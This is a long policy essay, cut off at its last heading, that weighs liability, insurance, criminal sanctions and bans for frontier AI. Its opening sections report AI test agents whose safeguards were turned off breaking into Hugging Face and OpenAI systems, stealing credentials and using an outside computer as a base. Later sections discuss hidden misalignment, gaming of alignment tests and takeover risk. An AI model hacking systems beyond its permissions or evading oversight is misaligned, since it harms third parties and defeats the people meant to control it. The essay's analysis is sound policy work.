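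Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a pattern across several alerts revealed the intruder. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had gone to local police before it knew who was responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none. In fact, the main model was still held by its developer, which had turned the safeguards off.

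Working out what the agents had done was a large job. Hugging Face first tried commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. It also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer they had taken over as a base. From these, it reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

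Investigators found out who was responsible partly by accident. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which the agents had also been attacking. That activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but it led OpenAI's investigators to an outside account where the agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials.

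On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These matches led OpenAI to realise that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison 2026). OpenAI announced the connection the next day (OpenAI 2026).

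The source was identified a week after the attack ended, which is quick for a computer crime but far too late to stop this one. According to Willison's timeline, the agents went from a first foothold to administrator control of several Hugging Face systems in under 13 hours. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI through the server name in its evidence, but the link would have been harder to prove if OpenAI had not kept records and been willing to share them.

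Better monitoring could have caught the attack sooner. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on some of the recorded sessions and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This finding better supports requiring developers to monitor their own tests than banning the model.

An inspector enforcing such a rule would first have to find out about tests that a company runs internally. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 91-page independent analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and June fell outside that period. Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw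 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Knowing which model did it has not settled whether anyone committed a crime. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread out of control across the internet in 1988. A court convicted Robert Morris, the student who released it, though he said he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris had deliberately released a program that entered other people's computers, while OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

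### Downloaded copies

If a criminal had carried out the same attack with a downloaded model on a private server, Hugging Face could still have noticed it, because its alerts depended on what happened to its own machines. But the model's publisher would have known nothing about the attack, no developer would have held matching records, and there would have been no call on 20 July.

RUSI found that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, whose developers keep the weights. This is limited evidence that criminals prefer closed models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can study their users and publish what they find, whereas nobody can do the same for people who run a model at home. Criminals may well prefer closed models, which are generally more capable and need no equipment, but the same pattern would appear if they used open and closed models equally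 and only their use of closed models was recorded.

Running the best open-weight models privately is still expensive. Balston estimates that the hardware for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. A criminal who rents it leaves a payment record, but this shows only that a customer used some chips. Many people instead pay an inference provider, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers. These companies can screen requests but are not obliged to. Balston reviewed the published documentation of five prominent ones and found none that described a mandatory safety filter on every request and answer. A user blocked by one company's filter can try another company.

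A ban on possessing downloaded models would do little to make up for poor detection, because smaller models fit on a laptop, where the police are unlikely to find them without a search. Possession also has no victim who might report it, unlike fraud or hacking. Publication is the easiest act to detect at this stage. A company that releases weights usually announces it under its own name, so a regulator can identify the release immediately, though nobody can recall the copies. Theft of the weights is harder to detect because the thief has no reason to announce it.

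## Actors whom no sanction can reach

Even if the police caught every offender, a penalty would deter only people who have something to lose. Even a rich company may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, if it builds something that could destroy a city.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that actors who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause take too little care, do too much of a dangerous activity and buy too little insurance.

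*On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) gives a numerical example of the lack of care. A safety device costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 7%. It is worth buying because it prevents $3,000 of expected harm. But an owner with only $20,000 can't lose more than that, so the same cut in risk saves him only $600 in expected losses. Unless he is very averse to risk, he won't buy the device.

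The same owner will probably not buy insurance either, because full cover costs $10,000 at a fair price, and $8,000 of that pays for damage the victims would otherwise bear.

Too much activity is the hardest of these problems to fix with safety rules. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm. A regulator can make the utility build the plant carefully. But the utility still doesn't bear the full expected cost of accidents, so it may build a nuclear plant when a coal plant would have been better.

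A negligence rule gets more care out of a poor owner than strict liability does, as long as the court knows what proper care would have been. Under strict liability, the owner in the example buys the device only if he has more than about $33,000, because 3% of his assets has to exceed $1,000. Under negligence, he buys it if he has more than $10,000, because buying it frees him from liability altogether and so only 10% of his assets has to exceed $1,000.

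### Punishing the act when the harm is too big to pay for

A fine for the dangerous act can be small enough for the actor to pay, as with the badly maintained oil tanks. In an example from Shavell's 2003 chapter, an act brings the actor a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society is better off without the act. If the state waits for the harm and then demands 1,000, an actor who owns less than 500 will go ahead, because he expects to lose less than 50 on average. If the state instead charges 100 for each act, anyone who owns at least 50 will hold back.

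That comparison assumes that officials catch every act. If they catch one in four, the actor needs assets of 200 before a fine can deter him, and if they catch one in ten he needs 500, the same as under the harm-based sanction. So the act-based sanction deters poorer people only if the chance of catching the act is higher than the chance that it does harm. For rare disasters this condition is easy to meet. If the chance of harm were 1 in 10,000, a harm-based sanction would deter only people with at least 500,000, whereas inspectors who caught one act in a hundred could deter anyone with at least 5,000.

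Act-based sanctions also work better than harm-based ones on actors who underestimate the risk. If an actor wrongly believes that the chance of harm is 1%, he expects a harm-based sanction of 1,000 to cost him 10. That is less than his benefit, so he goes ahead however rich he is. A fine of 100 that he is sure to pay for the act itself stops him whatever he believes about the risk.

The drawback of act-based sanctions is that the state punishes many people who did no harm. Garoupa and Obidzinski's *The Scope of Punishment* finds that, in a simple model, act-based and harm-based sanctions deter equally well, but act-based sanctions fall on more people, with a lower penalty for each. If a thousand people commit Shavell's act, about a hundred of them cause harm and would owe 1,000 each under harm-based sanctions, while all thousand would owe 100 each under act-based ones.

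### People ready to die, states and AI systems

Some actors would not respond to any sanction. The hijackers of September 2001 meant to die, so no prison term could have deterred them. Airlines later fitted reinforced cockpit doors, which keep a hijacker out whether or not he fears prison.

A person who is ready to die usually needs supplies, and the people who sell them mostly want to live and stay out of prison. Sanctions on chemical dealers can therefore hinder a poisoner whom no sanction could deter. This is probably the best argument for controlling a means when sanctions cannot deter the final user, but it applies only where a court can punish a supplier.

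States are out of reach for a different reason, because one country's courts generally can't try another state for its official acts. In February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said they thought it was a television prank, and by May 2019 both were free. Several North Korean suspects had flown out of Malaysia on the day of the killing. Governments can respond to a state with embargoes or force, but North Korea had already been under embargoes for years.

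Foreign companies are also partly out of reach. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, local courts can deal with the firm, but the American developer's legal responsibility is unsettled. Similarly, an American court could order Moonshot AI, the publisher of Kimi K3, to pay damages, but collecting them from assets in China would be harder.

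An AI system has no money or body, so it cannot be fined or imprisoned. Its developer can penalise bad behaviour during training, but that works by changing the model, whereas a legal penalty works by threatening someone who stays the same. The threat of deletion could influence a model only if deletion would frustrate one of its goals, and a model with such a goal would also have a reason to hide what it was doing.

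The law can instead hold someone else responsible, as it holds employers liable for their employees. Shavell calls this a useful remedy if the other party has assets at stake and can control whoever does the damage. OpenAI had plenty of assets when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it could have monitored them better. When a model runs on hijacked servers with no human operator, no one meets both conditions.

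### Can AI developers pay?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether the leading AI companies would be judgment-proof if a court ordered them to pay $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most commercial insurers will cover for one company. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

Using figures from mid-2025, he found it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would fail the test, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money unless the lawsuit scared investors off.

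The big companies have grown since. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned $127.58 billion in revenue and $40.58 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that rate, $20 billion is about two weeks of revenue, or about half of that quarter's operating income.

Anthropic's valuation has risen far above the roughly $60 billion that Trout used. By mid-2026 investors had put in another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The prospectus that the company filed in October for its share sale showed a net loss of $80.7 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's shares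 rose. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so a $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of it.

Both companies have also promised large sums to others. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, and Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. These payments are spread over many years and are supposed to come from future revenue. If an AI disaster destroyed that revenue, the victims would probably have to share what was left with chip suppliers and data-centre owners. Anthropic's valuation would be little help, because the same disaster would scare off investors.

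A small firm that modifies open-weight models may own almost nothing, since removing a model's safety training can cost less than a dollar. Even if the firm has $2 million, a $20 billion judgment is ten thousand times what it can pay.

The table shows how this affects the incentives of a company that cares only about the damages it expects to pay. The precaution is hypothetical and halves a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster.

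| Harm if disaster happens | Value of the precaution to society | Value to a lab with $131 billion | Value to a firm with $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $1 million | $1 million | $100 |
| $1 trillion | $50 million | $6.55 million | $100 |
| $10 trillion | $500 million | $6.55 million | $100 |

In the first row, the lab has the right incentive and the small firm has almost none. In the other rows, the lab is judgment-proof too. Trout's test measures how much loss insurers can bear, but a harm can exceed that. So the biggest developers can pay for a bad accident, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a region's hospitals for a week, but not for a pandemic.

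Trout himself thinks that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. The standard model counts only what a company owns today, but real companies also want to protect their future profits. He is more worried about the race for market share, overly optimistic founders, and safety research that benefits competitors who didn't pay for it. These are good reasons to doubt that a solvent developer will take enough care. As the example of the optimist showed, they favour act-based sanctions over waiting for harm, but they don't by themselves require a ban.

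All these sums can be awarded only if a court still exists. After a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, there might be no judges to hear the case and no money worth collecting. Trout takes it as obvious that no commercial insurer can cover risks to humanity's existence. The company's directors would probably die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but each can lose only their own life. A director who accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of death in return for a fortune imposes the same risk on everybody else, and no lawsuit could add a penalty for their deaths.

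### Compulsory insurance

The law could require dangerous companies to buy liability insurance, as most countries require of drivers. Whether this makes them more careful depends on whether the insurer can check their precautions. In the example of the $1,000 safety device, an insurer who can check for the device will take $3,000 off the premium of an owner who has it, so the owner buys it. An insurer who can't check charges the same premium either way, so the owner has no reason to buy the device. He may take even less care than he did uninsured, when he stood to lose $20,000. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would make people less careful.

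An insurer could inspect a large AI developer's security and monitoring, or refuse cover until the company fixed a weakness. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) expects insurers to do this because disasters are too rare to price from past claims. American nuclear insurers already send specialised engineers to inspect reactors.

The market doesn't provide such cover by itself. According to Trout's 2025 article, existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. He proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only, through one specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the major developers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, since the developer would then be insuring itself.

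A mandate would hit small firms much harder. Cover of $20 billion against a 1-in-10,000 annual risk costs at least $2 million a year, which is everything the small firm in the table owns. It would have to close or stop modifying dangerous models. That may be the right result, but the insurer would then be deciding who may operate, much as a licensing authority does. Shavell raises a similar worry about requiring minimum assets. A chemical plant might do several million dollars of harm at worst but only $100,000 on average, and a rule that its owner must have $2 million would shut out people who could easily pay for the average harm.

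Insurance rules also need someone to check who is insured. Police can stop an uninsured car on the road, but they have no similar opportunity to stop an uninsured person running a downloaded model on a laptop. Even if that person had insurance, the insurer could not see how carefully they used the model.

### The nuclear model

In 1957, when private insurers would not cover the full risk of a reactor accident, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Each large reactor site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions would have provided roughly $16 billion in 2024. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has committed to consider what to do about any damage beyond it.

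Trout's 2024 paper proposes a similar scheme for AI, in which only developers would be liable for catastrophes, without proof of fault, and the law would cap their total liability. Making one party liable reduces lawsuits and lets insurers know which claims they will have to pay. A company can never pay more than it has, so liability always has a limit in practice. A cap well above the company's own wealth, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, leaves victims better off than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

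Japan's 1961 law set no cap on a reactor operator's liability and required insurance of ¥120 billion per site. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the compensation bill passed ¥10 trillion, more than eighty times the insured sum. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, was one of the largest utilities in the world, but the state had to take control of it in 2012 to keep it going.

Sharing the bill gives every company a reason to watch the others. American nuclear operators run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants and spreads good practice. Trout recounts how the institute once got a utility's chief executive removed by showing the board warnings that management had ignored. A handful of frontier developers could plausibly monitor each other in the same way, though they compete far more fiercely than electric utilities do.

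The nuclear example is weaker as an alternative to controlling the means, because nuclear liability rules have never replaced such controls. Nobody may run a power reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Price-Anderson determines who pays for accidents at plants the regulator has already approved, and Trout says his scheme would not replace regulation either.

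### Punitive damages for harms nobody can insure

Gabriel Weil, who wants tort law at the centre of AI governance, has proposed that courts charge companies in advance for disasters that no company could pay for and no insurer would cover. After a smaller accident that revealed the same danger, courts would award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation that is usually reserved for malicious or reckless conduct.

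Suppose a model carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $1 billion. It also carries a 1-in-100 risk of a smaller accident that does $50 million of damage. To make the developer take the full $1 billion into account in advance, a court would have to add $1 billion / 0.01, or $100 billion, to the damages for the smaller accident. The logic is sound, and it doesn't require a court to survive the disaster, because the threat of these damages influences the developer beforehand.

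An award of $100 billion is 2,000 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. A company with $131 billion could just about pay it, but one with $2 million could not, so this remedy for the judgment-proof problem recreates it for all but the richest developers. Insurance might not help, since American law sometimes forbids insuring against punitive damages. The required award also grows without limit as the dangerous model becomes less likely to cause a smaller accident first, just as the optimal fine does as detection becomes rarer.

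### Prison for executives

Criminal liability can threaten people with prison as well as the loss of money. Shavell points out that people who would risk their assets may behave differently if they could go to prison, although imprisonment is expensive for society. The threat of prison could reach the founder of a penniless start-up as easily as the head of Alphabet.

It could also help with companies so rich that fines don't matter to them. California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.001% of what Anthropic has on hand. A personal charge against the executive who signed a false safety report would probably get more attention.

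American law has a precedent for convicting executives of violations they did not personally commit. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rats in a company warehouse, although he had left the cleaning to subordinates. His fines totaled $250. A sentence severe enough to deter a billionaire would be harder to impose on someone who personally did nothing wrong.

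Prison has an upper limit too. A life sentence is the same whether the defendant's decision killed ten people or ten million, and an executive who is sure the model is safe won't expect to serve it. These weaknesses matter less if the offence is breaking a safety rule, because the executive then faces punishment even if no disaster happens.

### Who is out of reach at each stage

The developers who carry out large training runs are mostly companies that courts can punish, and a frontier run costs so much that anyone who can afford one has a lot to lose. Sanctions can reach these companies for harms of around $20 billion, so liability backed by fines for dangerous acts could provide much of the deterrence needed. Sanctions fail for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them and perhaps no court would survive to order payment. They also fail against any state that trains a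 model for its own purposes, but a ban in another country would not bind that state either.

Much the same is true while a known developer holds the weights. Some of its users may be penniless or suicidal, but the developer can refuse to serve them, and a court can punish the developer if it doesn't. The developer is also responsible for the model's own actions. Sanctions can't reach a foreign intelligence service that steals the weights, so they can only give the developer a reason to guard the weights.

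Once copies of a model are public, sanctions can't deter the actors who worry people most: the small firm with nothing to lose, the attacker who expects to die, and a model running with no human in charge. The ordinary threat of punishment still works on most people who download a model. The publisher may well be solvent, but it has already released the model, which was the one act a sanction could have discouraged.

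Punishment does not deter an attacker who expects to die, so a possession offence helps only if the police find the file in time to stop the attack.

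## Harm that cannot be undone

Damages rest on the assumption that money can repair a loss. If a man's tree falls on his neighbour's garage, he can pay for a new roof and leave the neighbour about as well off as before. No payment brings back a dead child or an extinct bird. But the threat of having to pay can make people careful even when the harm would be permanent, so permanence alone is not a reason to reject liability. A cost-benefit test counts a death as one more large loss, and American agencies value preventing one at more than $10 million. Anyone who wants the law to intervene early because a harm is permanent has to show why permanence matters beyond the size of the loss.

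### Irreversible and catastrophic

A harm is irreversible if nobody can repair it within a useful time or at a bearable cost. A harm is catastrophic if it is enormous, whether or not people can recover from it. The extinction of a snail that lived on one island is irreversible but not catastrophic. Millions of people lost their jobs in the financial crisis of 2008, but most economies recovered within a decade. An engineered pandemic could be both irreversible and catastrophic.

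The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Irreversibility* (2010) that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes two narrower meanings. A loss may close off choices that people would later have wanted, so a precaution that keeps those choices open has what economists call option value. Or the lost thing may have been unique, so nothing can replace it. In practice, the line between reversible and irreversible losses is blurred. Because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, Sunstein describes climate change as threatening to be irreversible for all practical purposes.

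### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published articles working out the theory of option value. They considered choices that cannot be reversed, such as clearing a wilderness, made by someone who expects to know more later. If that person only compares the average benefit of clearing with the average cost, they will clear too often, because the comparison leaves out the value of being able to act on the new knowledge. This is true even if they do not mind taking risks.

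Suppose a government could dam a valley and earn 10 units of money this decade and 10 in the next. Flooding the valley would destroy a plant that grows nowhere else and has a 40% chance of yielding a medicine worth 40 in the next decade. Botanists will know by the end of this decade whether the plant will yield the medicine.

| Choice | Plant is useless (60%) | Plant is useful (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
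| Build now | 20 | −20 | 4 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building now beats never building, so a government that considered only those two choices would flood the valley. Waiting is better than either, because the government then builds only if the plant turns out to be useless. In general, waiting beats building now if

p × (L − B₂) > B₁

where p is the chance that the harm is real, L is its size, and B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of going ahead in the first and second periods. Here the left side is 0.4 × 30, or 12, and the right side is 10.

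The result depends on the loss being permanent. If the government could drain the valley and restore the plant free of charge, it would build now and drain the valley only if the plant proved useful. That plan would be worth 16 on average. The result also depends on how likely the botanists are to find an answer. If they had only an even chance, waiting would be worth 3 and the government should build now.

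Option value therefore supports a delay that yields knowledge. It is a weak argument for a permanent ban, since a government that never intends to reopen the question has no use for the option.

### Precaution and its own permanent costs

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) turns this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. If a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later, unless the option is too expensive. An investor similarly pays a premium for the right to buy a share at a fixed price. In the dam example, the premium is the 10 that the dam would have earned this decade.

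His second rule calls for special precautions against worst cases, permanent or not. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for it. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. For example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing ten million people amounts to 1,000 deaths on average, but it is easy to treat it as nothing. Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes the outcome is uncertain in the strict sense that nobody can assign it a probability.

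The point about uncertainty matters most for AI and is the easiest to abuse. Without probabilities, a regulator cannot weigh harms by how likely they are. One old proposal is to choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad, but that gives a barely imaginable disaster as much weight as a plausible one.

Sunstein had earlier criticised stronger forms of precaution. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak form, under which governments may not use scientific doubt to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers such versions sensible. But a rule against every step that might do serious harm would also rule out many bans, because bans can do serious harm too. If a regulator holds back a new drug until its safety is certain, patients die whom the drug would have saved.

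Deaths from the lack of a drug are as permanent as any the drug might cause, and giving up other technologies can also do permanent harm. Suppose that waiting a decade to build the dam leaves a town without water and its people move away for good, a loss of 3. That loss lowers the value of waiting to 3, below the 4 from building. For frontier AI, the permanent costs of delay could include patients who die before a new medicine arrives and a lead over a rival country that a government can't win back. The fact that harm from AI is irreversible therefore doesn't settle whether to ban it, because some of the harm from a ban is irreversible too.

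### From banning use to banning stockpiles

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. It is a conduct rule, so states could still invent, make and store these weapons. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others joined on condition that they could reply in kind, so they promised only not to use the weapons first. Italy, a party since 1928, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Nazi Germany, also a party, made thousands of tonnes of the nerve agent tabun without breaching the Protocol.

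A ban on use alone was weak because a state with full depots could honour the Protocol for decades and then break it within hours. No court was likely to punish its leaders, and compensation could not help the dead. Its neighbours knew this and kept stocks of their own, which gave it a reason to keep more. A state that has destroyed its weapons must rebuild a factory and fill new shells before it can use them, which takes time and may attract attention.

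The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or keep germ weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical weapons. According to its preamble, the 1972 treaty aims to exclude completely the possibility that anyone will use such agents as weapons, which a rule against use alone could not achieve.

Permanent harm was only part of the reason for the ban on germ weapons. Governments agreed to that ban first partly because their generals saw little use for a weapon that acts slowly and can infect the side that released it. Armies valued chemical weapons more, and banning them took another two decades.

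The Chemical Weapons Convention set up a body of inspectors, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last stocks that members had declared. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed bad meat.

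### The smallpox offence

Treaties bind states, so governments need criminal laws to reach private people. The American law on variola, the virus that causes smallpox, is one of the strictest. Congress passed it in 2004. The law, published in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to knowingly produce, synthesise, acquire, transfer, possess or use the virus, and prosecutors don't have to show that the holder meant any harm. The only exception is for people acting under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The minimum sentence is 25 years in prison, rising to 30 if the offender uses the virus or threatens to, and to life if anybody dies.

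Smallpox is one of the clearest examples of a means that could cause harm that cannot be undone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and two official repositories keep the virus for research. If it escaped, it could bring back a disease that took decades to eradicate, among people who mostly have no immunity.

There is also little reason to oppose the ban. Congress found that no private person or company has a legitimate reason to hold the virus without government permission, and it made the same finding about nuclear weapons and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. A missile that brings down an airliner kills hundreds of people, not millions, so the lack of any lawful private use seems to have mattered at least as much as the scale of the harm.

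For most germs other than variola, the rules depend on the holder's purpose. Officials may seize a biological agent, or get a court order against the person who keeps it, if its type or quantity has no apparent peaceful justification. The owner can defeat the seizure by showing that the purpose is peaceful and the quantity reasonable, a defence that holders of variola do not have.

This narrow ban covers any derivative of the main smallpox strain that contains more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. That left some doubt about whether it also covered close relatives such as vaccinia, the virus in smallpox vaccine. The Justice Department's *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008) concluded that the offence does not cover natural relatives.

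The offence also does not cover dangerous material that everyone has forgotten. In 2014 workers clearing a storeroom on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Keeping them there had not been a crime, because nobody knew about them.

### AI and biological weapons

No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so the case for treating one like variola rests on trials, tests and forecasts. The most direct evidence about untrained people comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and the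 leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Participants received training only in basic safety.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

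Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it.

So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

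Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. But the models are now well over a year old and much weaker than current ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

AI makes a much bigger difference when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were over 17% accurate on biology questions and coding problems, compared with about 5% for novices without it. The contrast suggests that hands-on skill was still a barrier in 2025, but it gives little indication of how long the barrier will last.

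Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public reply to a critic that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much a model helps people with biology (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He added that the company had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. Its September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in a post that month, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic writes the thresholds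 itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the one for new weapons.

Reaching a threshold leads to stronger safeguards, but safeguards can fail unnoticed. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights one such case. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and raised its past estimate of the risk from known weapons. The new estimate was still no higher than "low".

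### AI acting on its own

A model might also do permanent harm without any human attacker if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It separately assessed reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company, and concluded that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe of either kind if the misalignment was known or appeared only in certain contexts. It thought the safeguards were only somewhat likely to work against a hidden misalignment that affected everything a model does, but it considered such a misalignment very unlikely.

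METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

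The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. If the reviewers are right about the reason, the reassurance will weaken as models improve.

A second review, based on much more access, covered AI that does AI research, which could make models more capable faster than anyone can test them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found a low risk of catastrophe from the July models. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

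Reviewers cannot go much further, because there is no agreed way to measure the danger. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for testing whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

### Estimates of takeover and extinction

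There are no settled methods for estimating the risk of catastrophe, so the published estimates are opinions, even when they come from experts in the technology. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of September 2026. Hubinger thinks current models pose little risk. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger described most models at the time as "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

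Others reject these estimates or doubt that anyone can make them. President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more carefully in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past AI takeovers to count and no accepted theory for calculating the odds of one. Their objection is to how the estimates are made, so the large gains in AI capability since 2024 do not answer it.

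In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among people with strong records of predicting world events and 3% among AI specialists. Both groups underestimated AI's progress. They expected it to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 or later, but it did so in 2025.

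Even the low figure of 0.38% is alarming, since across eight billion people it amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. But the benefit of a ban is only the share of those deaths it would prevent.

### What would have to be shown

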